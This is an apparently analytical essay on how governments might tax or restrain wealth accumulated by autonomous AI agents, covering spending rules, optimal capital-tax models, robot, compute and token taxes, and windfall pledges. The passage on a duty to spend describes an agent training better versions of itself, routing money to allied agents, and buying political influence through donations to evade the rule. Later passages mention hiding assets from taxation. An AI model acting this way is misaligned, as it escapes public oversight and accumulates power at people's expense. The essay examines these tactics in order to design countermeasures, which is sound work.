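None of the taxes cancels even the smaller advantage. The British and German charges were meant to imitate inheritance tax, but even inheritance tax would not be enough, because 40 percent every 30 years is equivalent to 1.7 percent a year (own calculation). A periodic charge also does not divide a fortune among heirs who may spend it, as a death does.

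### A duty to spend

Trammell and Patel suggest extending the foundation rule to individuals. A minimum spending rate would prevent the wealth of people who save a lot from outgrowing everyone else's. It could apply every year, or over a lifetime through a cap on inheritances. If the state confiscated whatever an owner was required to spend but didn't, they write, the rule would amount to "a somewhat ham-fisted 100% tax on saving above some bar". They like its simplicity and think it may help that the rule doesn't have to be called a tax.

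The proposal was meant for rich families, and only its yearly version would work for an AI agent, which has no lifetime and leaves no inheritance. The first fund has $100 million and an income of $10 million. If the agent had to spend 30 percent of its income, it could reinvest $7 million, the same as everyone else. If it spent only $1 million, the state would take the other $2 million. The rule would slow the fund's growth as much as a 30 percent capital income tax, but the agent could choose where the money goes.

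A minimum set as a share of income, like a capital income tax, would not need changing when returns rose, while a minimum based on wealth would. But the income-based minimum works only as long as the accounts show the income.

It is harder to define what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel note briefly that some people may try to "spend" in ways closer to investment, such as research and development. An AI agent could do this routinely. Suppose it earns $20 million and must spend $6 million. It uses the $6 million to train a better version of its own model and books the cost as research. If the model is worth what it cost, the agent's wealth has still grown by $20 million, although its accounts show growth of only $14 million. Spending on advertising, staff training and software for its own use would have much the same effect.

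The foundation rule offers little guidance here because it is lenient about what counts toward the 5 percent. Reasonable administrative costs count, as do buildings and equipment bought for charitable work. A foundation can also meet the requirement with a grant to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity. These accounts have no payout requirement, so the money may stay invested. An agent could similarly meet a payout rule by paying a second agent with the same goal.

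The old rule against accumulation suggests a stricter test of whether any person has received the money and can enjoy it. Dividends to human owners and gifts would count, but research, computer chips and payments to other AI-run companies would not. Wages would be a borderline case because people receive and enjoy them, but the agent gets work in return that may help it expand. A legislature that counted wages would encourage agents to employ people, but it would also let the agents grow faster than the minimum implies.

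Even dividends would need checking, since the owner might reinvest the money in the company the next day. The tax office would have to subtract whatever the owner put back, including as loans. It would also have to check where the rest went, because a dividend handed to the same agent to manage is still AI-held wealth.

An agent required to give away $6 million a year could choose recipients useful to it, such as political campaigns, newspapers or a town whose voters would then defend it. Its influence would grow faster even though its wealth grew more slowly, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who worries about wealth because of the power it brings. The law could remove that choice by sending the money to the treasury or dividing it equally among all residents, but the duty to spend would then be an ordinary tax.

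## What rate do economic models recommend, and what does it cost in growth?

Economists usually choose the tax rate that would leave people best off over time. Korinek and Lockwood apply this test to an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy and, on their simplest assumptions, find a rate of about 4 percent a year. That tax would eventually raise a great deal of money, but it would hardly slow the entity's growth.

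### The harvesting model

Output in the model is *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the capital stock and *A* is what each dollar of capital becomes after a year, counting both new output and the capital that has not worn out. If $100 million of machines becomes $125 million, *A* is 1.25. Labor does not appear because machines do all the work. The model also assumes that the thousandth factory is as productive as the first.

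The entity first spends a fraction 1 − γ of the $125 million on its own projects, which the government cannot tax, where γ is the discount factor that measures the entity's patience. With γ at 0.96, it spends $5 million, which leaves γ*AK*, or $120 million. The government takes a share τ of this and gives it to people, who have no other income. The rest is next year's capital, so the capital stock is multiplied each year by (1 − τ)γ*A*.

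People therefore consume τγ*AK* a year. The government wants to maximize their satisfaction over all future years. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and each year counts β times as much as the year before. β is thus a discount factor like γ, but it describes human patience. The best tax rate turns out to be

τ = 1 − β,

which is 4 percent at the standard value of 0.96.

The 4 percent rate balances revenue now against revenue later. A 5 percent tax would raise a quarter more from the same capital, but it would leave about 1 percent less capital after one year and 2 percent less after two. After about 21 years, it would bring in less money a year than the 4 percent tax (own calculation). The best rate depends on how much the government cares about later years. It is 1 percent with β at 0.99 and 10 percent with β at 0.90.

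Neither *A* nor γ affects the result. A more productive entity makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, which is a reason to take more now. With logarithmic satisfaction, these two effects cancel exactly.

Korinek and Lockwood call this a capital income tax, but it works like a wealth tax charged at the end of the year because it falls on the surviving capital as well as on new output. In the example, the 4 percent rate takes $4.8 million, or 24 percent of the $20 million by which the entity's capital would otherwise have grown (own calculation). That is six times what a 4 percent tax on profits would take.

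The same rule would apply to a nonprofit that ran such an AI for everyone's benefit. According to Korinek and Lockwood, it should give people a share 1 − β of its resources every year and reinvest the rest. In addition to the basic 4 percent tax, they suggest taxing any identifiable rent at rates that could approach 100 percent.

### Revenue or restraint

In a footnote, Korinek and Lockwood consider people who dislike uneven living standards more than the logarithm implies. Such people would want to take more from the entity early on, because later generations will be much richer. The best rate is then

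τ = 1 − β^σ (γ*A*)^(σ − 1),

where σ measures how readily people give up consumption now for more of it later. The logarithmic case is σ = 1. With σ at 0.5, β at 0.96 and γ*A* at 1.2, the rate is about 11 percent.

The next table shows how each rate would affect an entity that starts with $100 million. The last row uses the rate at which the entity's capital stops growing, 1 − 1/(γ*A*).

| Yearly tax | Growth after tax | First-year revenue | Capital after 30 years | Yearly revenue after 30 years |
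|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $0 | $23.7 billion | $0 |
| 4% | 15.2% | $4.8 million | $7.0 billion | $335 million |
| 11% | 6.8% | $13.2 million | $720 million | $95 million |
| 16.7% | 0% | $20 million | $100 million | $20 million |

*Own calculation from Korinek and Lockwood's model, with γA at 1.2.*

A government that taxed the entity enough to stop its growth would collect more at first than one that charged 4 percent, but it would collect less from the twelfth year on, and far less after 30 years. Once pensions and hospitals depended on the money, a finance ministry would have a strong reason to resist a higher rate, and the people who received the payments might well agree.

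The 4 percent rate does not depend on any growth advantage, since the model contains no other owners for the entity to outgrow. If other owners' wealth grew by 14 percent a year, 4 percent would fall just short of the break-even rate of 5 percent. The shortfall would be far larger in a faster-growing economy. With γ*A* at 2, the logarithmic formula still gives 4 percent, and the entity's capital would grow by 92 percent a year. The version with σ at 0.5 gives 31 percent, which would leave growth of 39 percent (own calculations).

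### How secure is the tax?

The entity in the model spends the same share of its resources on itself at any tax rate because it has logarithmic preferences. With other preferences, it could save more or less in response to a tax. An Expansionist agent fits the assumption of a constant share even better than the model's entity, because it spends nothing on itself and reinvests whatever is left after tax.

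It would presumably react in other ways, though, such as moving its assets out of reach. The model does not account for such evasion. If the entity in the table hid a tenth of its capital from the 4 percent tax, the hidden part would exceed the taxed part after about 54 years (own calculation).

The model also assumes a single government that stays in power permanently and whose preferences never change. Real governments are often less patient, which under the formula would lead them to tax more heavily. A society that cared deeply about distant generations would tax the least and let the AI's capital grow fastest, which is an odd recommendation for anyone who considers that accumulation dangerous.

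Weinzierl questions whether the future revenue would ever arrive. If people still control the AI, they will live amid such abundance that some lost investment seems "at most a minor concern". If they do not, which Weinzierl thinks is closer to what Korinek and Lockwood have in mind, Weinzierl is unsure whether people would still control the tax system and doubts that taxation would mean much.

In a middle case, people can tax the AI now but may lose that ability later. If the chance of losing it for good is 5 percent each year, revenue left for next year is worth less because people may never receive it. The discount factor in the formula falls from 0.96 to 0.912, and the best tax rate rises from 4 to 8.8 percent. With a 10 percent yearly chance, the best rate is 13.6 percent. If the yearly chance is above about 13 percent, the best tax would make the entity's capital shrink (own calculation,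 which treats the loss as equally bad whenever it comes).

Those rates still don't reflect the possibility that an AI would become harder to tax as it grew richer. If it did, a higher tax would also make later taxes easier to collect, and the best rate would be higher still. Someone who shares Weinzierl's doubt therefore has a reason to tax early and heavily, even if revenue is the only aim.

### The dispute over taxing capital at all

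For decades, many economists believed that the best long-run tax on capital was zero. The result comes from two mid-1980s papers, one by Christophe Chamley and one by Kenneth Judd. Judd modeled an economy in which workers spend everything they earn and capitalists own all the wealth. He concluded that even a government that cares only about the workers should eventually stop taxing the capitalists, because capital raises wages.

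One common explanation is that a capital tax acts like a sales tax that rises every year. If savings earn 5 percent a year, a 30 percent tax on capital income affects a saver like a sales tax of 15 percent on purchases made in ten years and 105 percent on purchases made in fifty (own calculation).

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, went back to the original models and found that the conclusion does not follow from them. Judd's proof took for granted that the economy settles into a steady state in which both classes go on consuming. Straub and Werning show that when the government gives no weight to the capitalists' welfare, the outcome depends on how readily capitalists shift their spending over time:

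- If capitalists have logarithmic preferences, the best wealth tax settles at 1 − β, the same rate as in Korinek and Lockwood's model.
- If they are less willing to shift their spending, which Straub and Werning describe as the case most economists find realistic, the tax keeps rising. Capitalists who expect high taxes later save more now, and the government exploits this. In one numerical example, the tax eventually reaches about 85 percent of wealth.
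- If they are more willing, the tax does fall to zero in the end, but possibly only after centuries at high rates.

The two models arrive at a rate of 1 − β for the same reason. Judd's workers have no savings, so they can provide for the future only by leaving money with the capitalists now and taxing it later. People in Korinek and Lockwood's model do the same with the AI.

But the same rate affects growth very differently in the two models. In the logarithmic case of Straub and Werning, returns fall as capital accumulates, until the capital stock stops growing. With β at 0.96, capital then earns 8.5 percent before tax and 4.2 percent after it, so a 4 percent wealth tax takes about half of the return (own calculation). In Korinek and Lockwood's model, returns never fall, and the AI's capital keeps growing at 15.2 percent. The effect of a 4 percent tax on an AI's growth therefore depends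 mostly on whether returns diminish, and economists disagree about whether they would under full automation.

Both results also assume that the government gives no weight to the owner's welfare. For the logarithmic case, Straub and Werning give a formula that includes this weight. If an extra dollar for the capitalists is worth half as much to the government as an extra dollar for the workers, the best rate drops from 4 to about 2 percent, and if the two are worth the same, it drops to zero (own calculation). By extension, someone who thinks an AI's projects are valuable in themselves would choose a lower tax on the AI.

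Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, attribute the positive tax rates instead to the government's wish to seize existing wealth. People cannot undo past saving, so a one-time levy on it does no harm to future investment as long as nobody expects another. The older models rule out such a levy and cap the yearly tax on capital income, so the government in them keeps capital taxes high for many years instead. Chari, Nicolini and Teles (2020), in *Optimal capital taxation revisited*, showed that if the government must honor earlier promises about what existing wealth will be worth, the best capital tax is zero, at least with the preferences that economists usually assume.

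Such promises matter because human savers who fear a seizure may stop saving. An Expansionist agent would keep investing however often the government broke its promises, so this is a weak reason to spare its wealth. The concern still applies to the people who put up the agent's first capital, since they would hesitate to finance another one. A tax only on wealth well above the original investment might avoid most of that problem.

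Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extreme answers come from an oddity in how mathematicians treat infinity and have little bearing on actual policy. Straub and Werning's second case supports this view, because as the tax climbs toward its limit, the consumption of the workers it is supposed to help falls toward zero, which no government would accept. Over the first 20 to 30 years, the numerical examples with preferences close to logarithmic all move toward a wealth tax of around 5 percent, which is 1 − β for the value of β that Straub and Werning use. Anyone planning for the next few decades can largely ignore whether the rate ends up at zero or 85 percent several centuries later.

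### What the tax costs in growth

A tax on capital reduces growth more when capital drives that growth. In the standard growth model, a permanent tax leaves the economy with less capital than it would otherwise have, but output eventually grows as fast as before, at the pace of technical progress. If output is instead proportional to capital (*Y* = *AK*), a permanent tax reduces the growth rate itself, and the loss compounds. After 50 years of a 4 percent tax, the economy in Korinek and Lockwood's model would be 13 percent as large as without the tax (own calculation).

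People in that model lose nothing as a result, because without the tax they would have no income. They would lose if they owned the capital. Suppose human savers with logarithmic preferences earn 20 percent a year in a fully automated economy. A 30 percent tax on their capital income, returned to them in equal payments, would cut their consumption growth from 15.2 to 9.4 percent a year (own calculation from Korinek and Lockwood's saving condition).

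Before full automation, the cost also includes lower wages, which Albrecht expects when savers respond to a tax by building less capital. How much less they build depends on how easily firms can replace machines with workers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative cost of the two changes by 1 percent.

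If the tax raises the pre-tax return that capital must earn by 1 percent, the capital stock falls by about 0.8 percent when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income. It falls by about 5 percent when the elasticity is 1.5 and workers receive 30 percent (own calculation from the standard formula). AI is expected to move the economy from the first case toward the second. According to Albrecht, the features that make capital accumulate explosively also make taxing it costly for workers.

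This argument applies to a tax on everyone. A tax on a single agent can reduce the economy's growth only by the amount that agent was contributing. If the agent owns 1 percent of all capital and grows by 20 percent a year, a tax that stopped its growth would reduce the growth of the total capital stock by 0.2 percentage points if the government spent all the revenue on consumption. If the agent owns half, the loss would be 10 percentage points (own calculation). If the government instead reinvested the revenue at the same return, growth would not fall in either case.

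Restraining an agent early is therefore much cheaper than restraining it late. It may also be politically easier, since few people yet depend on the agent's output or on the taxes it pays. However, owning 1 percent of the world's capital is early only by comparison, since an agent with that share would already have several trillion dollars.

### Simulated taxes on wealth and income

Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy compares how different taxes affect inequality among households. It follows 2,000 simulated people for 600 periods, while the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50 to about 95 percent. Wealth concentrates because some people earn persistently higher returns than others. Each period, about 2 percent of the population dies and is replaced by poorer newcomers.

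Wossnig also tried to model tax avoidance realistically. In the model, owners shelter part of their wealth when the rate goes up, and they move about 2 percent of their shares abroad for each percentage point of wealth tax.

| Policy | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.63 |
| Income tax with a basic income | 0.58 |
| Wealth tax, 1% | 0.19 |
| Wealth tax, 2% | 0.15 |
| Wealth tax, 5% | 0.17 |

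Nearly all of the effect comes from the first percentage point of tax. Little of it is due to people moving shares abroad, since counting those shares changes the figure at a 5 percent tax only from 0.17 to 0.16.

An income tax that funds a basic income does little to change the distribution of wealth, probably because people spend most of the basic income instead of saving it. A basic income is also hard to finance. In Wossnig's model, an income tax of only 15 percent left the government with debts of about 420 times yearly output per person.

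A fall from 0.63 to 0.15 would turn a very unequal society into one with hardly any rich people, and Wossnig treats this effect as an upper bound. In the simulation, owners pay much of the tax by giving the state shares at book value, so nobody has to find a buyer, and share prices never fall. The state eventually owns most shares, so much of the wealth is no longer in private hands. Output is also always at its full potential, so the simulation is a poor guide to how much the tax would reduce growth.

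The result is even less reliable for AI-held wealth. In the simulation, a flat wealth tax evens out fortunes partly because it shrinks older fortunes while people keep buying shares with savings from their wages. People still earn wages because machines and workers remain complements, which also keeps growth within bounds. Deaths also break up fortunes. Neither wage savings nor deaths would even out wealth among immortal agents in a fully automated economy.

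### AI owners as foreigners

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares a wide range of policies without recommending a rate for any of them. Its framework divides production into physical capital and the thinking that directs it, which either people or AI can supply. AI software can spread almost immediately to all existing computers. Once AI can do all the thinking, hardware such as computers and robots becomes the scarce input, and the owners of physical capital receive nearly all income.

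Growiec and colleagues conclude that a policy can reduce inequality for long only if it changes who owns physical capital or who receives the income from it. A capital tax that funds a basic income would work if the basic income grew along with capital income. They have more confidence in giving everyone an equal, non-transferable share of the capital, partly because capital taxes can be highly distortionary. In their framework, the supply of the hardware being taxed also limits growth, so a tax that discouraged people from building it would be especially harmful to growth.

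They also consider the case where AI systems control part of the capital for purposes of their own. For a country's population, they argue, this is the same as foreign ownership, because in both cases the income goes to someone outside the population. The comparison helps explain why the models give an AI owner's welfare no weight. Governments setting a tax rarely count the welfare of foreign shareholders, and worry mainly that those shareholders will move their money elsewhere.

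A government that measures success by income equality among people could miss a large loss of income to AI systems. Suppose one person earns 90 from capital and another earns 10, and each also earns 20 in wages. Their incomes are 110 and 30. If AI systems take over nine tenths of each person's capital, those incomes fall to 29 and 21. The gap between them shrinks from 80 to 8, but their combined income falls from 140 to 50 (own calculation).

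Growiec and colleagues expect something similar if a human economy coexists with a faster-growing AI economy. Inequality among people might decline while the AI systems capture a growing share of everything. A government that judged its taxes by its citizens' Gini coefficient could then believe the taxes were working. It would have to count AI-held wealth separately, including any that nobody in the country owns, to find out whether that wealth was growing more slowly.

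## Would taxes on robots, compute or tokens slow accumulation?

Taxes on machines or AI output fall on purchases and sales that companies already record, whoever controls the company, so a government could collect them without measuring AI-held wealth. Most people who propose these taxes want to protect workers or replace tax revenue from wages, and the rates economists have calculated for those purposes are far too low to hold back an Expansionist agent.

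### How each tax enters the growth rate

The AI-run firm in the earlier example owns $100 million of equipment, earns $20 million a year and spends it all on more equipment. If everyone else's wealth grows by 14 percent a year, a tax must take $6 million a year from the firm to slow its growth to the same rate.

A tax on buying machines makes each reinvested dollar buy less. If the equipment never wears out, the rate has to be about 43 percent of the purchase price, so that the firm's $20 million pays for $14 million of machines and $6 million of tax. In general, a purchase tax at rate *t* lowers growth from *g* to *g* / (1 + *t*).

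Other taxes reduce the money available to buy machines without changing the machines' price. Suppose the firm sells $50 million of AI services a year and spends $30 million on running costs, including $5 million on electricity.

| What the tax falls on | Rate that cuts growth from 20% to 14% |
|---|---|
| Purchases of machines | 43% |
| Revenue from AI services | 12% |
| Electricity | 120% |

*Own calculation. The firm absorbs the whole tax and sells as much as before.*

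A token tax set as a percentage of the price works like the revenue tax in the table, and its effect depends on the profit margin. This firm keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales. If it kept only 10 cents, and so needed $200 million of sales to earn the same income, a 3 percent tax would be enough. If customers paid half the tax through higher prices, the rate would have to double (own calculations).

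Unlike a profit tax, a revenue tax still applies when a firm writes off all its new equipment. But a firm can avoid a token tax by using its models itself. An agent that earned its $20 million by trading shares or running factories with its own model would sell no tokens, so it would owe no token tax. It would still pay a compute tax when it bought chips, but if chips made up half of its spending on equipment, the rate on them would have to be about 86 percent (own calculation).

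A purchase tax slows growth much more when equipment wears out, because the firm pays the tax again on every replacement. Suppose 30 percent of the equipment wears out each year, and the firm has the $20 million left after replacing it. The firm then buys $50 million of machines a year, and a tax of 13.6 percent is enough to cut its growth to 14 percent (own calculation). A tax on computing hardware, which goes out of date quickly, would therefore slow the agent more than the same tax on buildings.

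A purchase tax doesn't cover anything the agent doesn't buy new. The agent could put its income into land or take over companies that already have machines. It could also build its own robots, unless the law treated them as purchases. If the tax made new chips more expensive for everyone, the chips the agent already owned would become more valuable too, so a tax that came late could make the agent richer.

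All these rates are for a tax that only the agent pays. If human-run firms pay it too, the tax narrows the gap without closing it, as a flat capital income tax does.

### Rates meant to protect workers

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the wage gap. The government in the model can see what people earn but not what kind of work they do. If it supports low earners generously, highly paid workers can cut their hours and collect the support as well. A robot tax narrows the wage gap and makes cutting hours less tempting, so the government can do more for routine workers.

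In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robot purchases is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that. By then, the routine workers who could no longer change occupation have retired, and the government wants younger people to learn non-routine skills. Automation raises total tax revenue in this model, so the reason for the tax differs from Bill Gates's 2017 argument that taxes on robots should replace those paid by the workers they displace.

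Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most assumptions about how robots and people work together and instead start from evidence on how robots have changed American wages at different income levels. One study they use found that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent. They then pair a small change in the robot tax with an income tax reform that leaves the distribution of well-being unchanged. The best robot tax is the one at which no such combination saves resources, so they don't need to decide how much society dislikes inequality. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives the published estimate of this tax as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. An April 2022 draft had put it at 3.78 to 6.42 percent.

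*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel 2018) complicates the case for any tax by adding a third group, manual workers such as cleaners, who earn less than routine workers. Taxing robots raises routine wages, which reduces inequality at the top but increases it at the bottom. The best rate for the US is 1.8 percent if people cannot change occupation, which is worth only about $21 per person per year, and 0.86 percent if they can, which is worth about $9. The published version, Thuemmel (2023), recommends subsidizing robots while they are expensive and taxing them once they get cheaper. It finds almost no gain from taxing robots differently from other equipment.

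The next table applies these rates to the AI-run firm.

| Source of the rate | Tax on robot purchases | Firm's growth, no wear | Firm's growth, 30% yearly wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues, first decade | 5.1% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| Costinot and Werning, published range | 1–3.7% | 19.3–19.8% | 18.2–19.5% |
| Thuemmel, 2018 | 0.86–1.8% | 19.6–19.8% | 19.1–19.6% |

*Own calculation. Without the tax, the firm grows by 20 percent a year, and canceling its growth advantage means cutting that to 14 percent.*

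None of these taxes comes close to slowing accumulation. They would also shrink as automation advanced, when someone worried about AI-held wealth would want them to rise. Rebelo and colleagues' tax ends when a generation retires, and Costinot and Werning find that the best rate can fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less.

*Automation and Taxation* (2021) summarizes work by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, who argue that the US tax system favors capital so much that firms automate jobs where machines have little or no real advantage over people. They use a model based on US tax rates to show how a reform could raise labor's share of income. Their argument supports taxing machines until that bias is gone, but it gives no reason to tax them further to slow a company that would grow quickly under neutral taxes.

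Protecting jobs and restraining an agent can call for different taxes. Suppose a robot costs $90,000 and saves $100,000 in wages. A 50 percent profit tax reduces the gain from $10,000 to $5,000, so the firm still buys the robot. A tax of $15,000 per robot turns the gain into a loss, so the firm keeps the worker. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives the general result that a proportional profit tax doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, while a tax on each robot does. But the profit tax may do more to slow compounding, because it takes half of what the agent could have reinvested. Under the robot tax, the agent could put its $90,000 into something else that earned nearly as much.

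### Tax what people use now, and machines later

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on final use from taxes on productive equipment. They favor taxing digital services, consumer chatbots and services such as robotic delivery while people are still the main consumers. They oppose taxes on owning robots or computing hardware, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their token tax would exempt sales to businesses. Otherwise a company would pay tax on the AI it used, and its customers would pay tax on a price that already included that tax.

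They would switch to taxing the AI's capital directly once AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a similar sequence. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the company envisions a tax on tokens sold to end users now and possibly a later tax on computing hardware, which could become "the only remaining mechanism to capture some of the windfall". Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the article says the company had no input into it.

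This order makes sense for raising revenue, but it could leave an early Expansionist agent untaxed for a long time. At Andon Market, the San Francisco shop with an AI manager, the tokens that the agent uses to choose inventory would be exempt because they are a business input. One agent could gain a large growth advantage while the economy was still in the first stage. A legislature could apply the later tax immediately to assets under AI control and exempt machines that people control. Officials would then have to determine who makes the decisions, which a tax on machines had seemed to make unnecessary.

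Some economists would rely even more on consumption taxes as automation advances, although an agent that never consumes would pay none. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) find that the best consumption tax rate is higher when machines can easily replace unskilled workers, with the extra revenue going to those workers.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

American politicians and executives have suggested many versions of these taxes. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists them, from fees on the water data centers use to taxes on layoffs, and notes that governments have long used taxes to limit concentrations of economic and political power.

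On August 7, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced a token tax bill in Congress, according to the press release *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, and the care of children and the elderly. One of the sponsors, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, says that the bill would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". That emphasis would not apply to an AI-run company that never employed anyone, because it would have no jobs to cut. Gates, who once proposed taxing robots, suggested taxing tokens later that August, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

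Several other versions are suggestions, not bills. Wossnig lists a federal charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, a 10 percent surcharge on token charges proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and a 3 percent levy on revenue from model usage proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's levy would lower the example firm's growth from 20 to 18.5 percent, and a 10 percent tax would lower it to 15 percent (own calculation). These effects are larger than those of the optimal robot taxes without wear, but they apply only to an agent that sells AI services and cannot pass the tax on.

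Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on the energy that data centers use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described her in June as a leading proponent of taxing the industry. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a new excise tax and smaller tax benefits for new data centers, according to Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. They complain that lawmakers have begun choosing taxes before deciding what the taxes are for.

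Virginia has gone further than Congress. Faivre and Cen report that its lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Utilities already measure electricity, so the tax is easy to calculate, but it is hard to separate the electricity used for AI from a data center's other uses. Faivre and Cen also point out that companies may move their computing to wherever the tax is lowest. An energy tax would do little to slow accumulation unless electricity is a large part of an agent's costs. A 10 percent tax on the example firm's electricity would lower its growth only to 19.5 percent (own calculation).

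The economist Simon Johnson, quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), calls a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow ...". Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that it would slow automation but considers it about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes it. The main problem with using a general compute tax to restrain an AI agent is that it would also slow hospitals, laboratories and the agent's human competitors.

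### Counting tokens

The most detailed plan for collecting a token tax comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They want the cloud companies that run AI models to act as a check on the companies that sell them. An audit would go through up to three stages:

- The cloud company compares the number of tokens reported for tax with its own usage records.
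- If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
- As a last resort, the AI company has to open its internal process to an outside auditor.

Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable but acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two stages. For now, the government would have to go straight to the last resort, which companies would resist because it exposes their intellectual property. A dishonest company could split the same text into fewer tokens, secretly use a cheaper model or hide the tokens a model generates while reasoning.

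The larger gap arises when a company runs a model on its own computers, because no cloud provider keeps records. The same would be true of an Expansionist agent with its own data centers. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring built into the hardware and an international registry of advanced chips. A registry that could find the agent's chips would also make it possible to tax compute without counting tokens.

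Dave Friedman, whose criticisms Wossnig summarizes, objects that a token is only an internal accounting unit. AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the token count without changing what they sell. Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a tax that encouraged more efficient tokenization would save energy. That is reasonable if the goal is to save energy, but the government would still lose revenue.

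Friedman also points out that prices per token have fallen roughly 200-fold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax on them is a fixed $1. A year later the same tokens would cost 5 cents, and the tax would be 20 times the price (own calculation). A tax set as a percentage of the bill, as Irwin and colleagues propose, avoids this problem. It also removes most of the difficulty with the unit, since the tax office can go by what customers paid. But it is then just an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

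Irwin and colleagues consider taxing computing operations instead, and concede that such a tax may be easier to audit. But they object that if a company halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, its tax also halves, even though the output displaces just as much human work. An agent could likewise keep its tax down by making its models more efficient.

Critics also expect a tax on American AI companies to help foreign ones. Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax would apply where the customer is, so a foreign company selling to Americans would owe it too. But the tax would miss anyone who downloads a foreign model and runs it at home, because they don't pay for tokens.

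In Wossnig's model, robot, compute and token taxes miss most of the license fees paid to foreign AI owners, just as a corporate tax does. A compute tax, for example, applies only to servers in the country. A digital services tax on what AI companies earn from local customers does capture those fees, and the version of the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose resembles it. But the US has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and Irwin and colleagues think governments would need to act together to withstand such pressure.

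### What counts as a robot

Robots are at least as hard to count as tokens. A robot tax is meant to apply to machines that replace workers and not to those that help them, but the same software can do both in one office. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubts that anyone can say what counts as one robot.

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, has proposed a way to tax automation without counting machines. According to Transformer, the proposal copies a Swiss tax that charges homeowners as if they received rent for the home they live in. A company would pay tax as if it still paid salaries to the workers it had replaced. If the AI-run firm had replaced ten people who earned $50,000 each, a 30 percent tax would cost it $150,000 a year, less than 1 percent of its income (own calculation).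 The bill would not rise as the firm grew unless it replaced more people.

Transformer also quotes Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, who thinks autonomous agents could be easier to define than earlier kinds of automation. A law aimed at AI-held wealth would not have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. It would still need a rule for companies in which an agent makes most decisions and a person signs off on them.

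South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, a change often called the first robot tax, but it never charged companies for owning or buying robots. If a credit fell from 5 to 3 percent of a machine's price, for example, the net price of a $100 machine would rise from $95 to $97, about the same effect as a 2 percent purchase tax (own calculation). The European Parliament debated an actual robot tax, but the EU never adopted one.

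The US could follow the Korean example on a larger scale, because its tax system still encourages companies to buy machines. Ramzanali mentions bonus depreciation, the federal rule for writing off equipment early, and state sales tax exemptions for data centers. Five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. If the AI-run firm could deduct only actual wear instead of writing off its purchases immediately, the ordinary 21 percent corporate tax would lower its growth from 20 to 15.8 percent, and a 27 percent tax on buying machines that never wear out would lower it by as much (own calculation).

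## Could windfall pledges or public shareholdings do the work of a tax?

A company can adopt a windfall clause just by signing it, whereas a robot tax or a token tax needs a legislature to pass it and an agency to collect it. Companies may be willing to pledge profits they don't expect to earn. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed such a pledge in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) so that people all over the world would share the gains from advanced AI. They were not trying to slow any company's growth, and they wanted signatories to keep enough money to reinvest.

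### How the pledge works

The signatory would be a company that builds or uses AI capable of earning extreme profits. It would sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The yearly donation depends on the company's profit before tax as a share of world output. In the example schedule, the company gives away:

- nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output
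- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent of anything above that.

O'Keefe and colleagues associate "windfall" with profits above 1 percent of world output, and found no company that had ever earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output.

The next table applies the schedule to a company run by an Expansionist agent. The company earns 20 percent a year on its capital and reinvests whatever it doesn't have to give away. World output is $120 trillion a year, roughly its present level.

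| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Donation | Share of profit donated | Company's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.05% | $0 | 0% | 20.0% |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | 0.8% | 19.8% |
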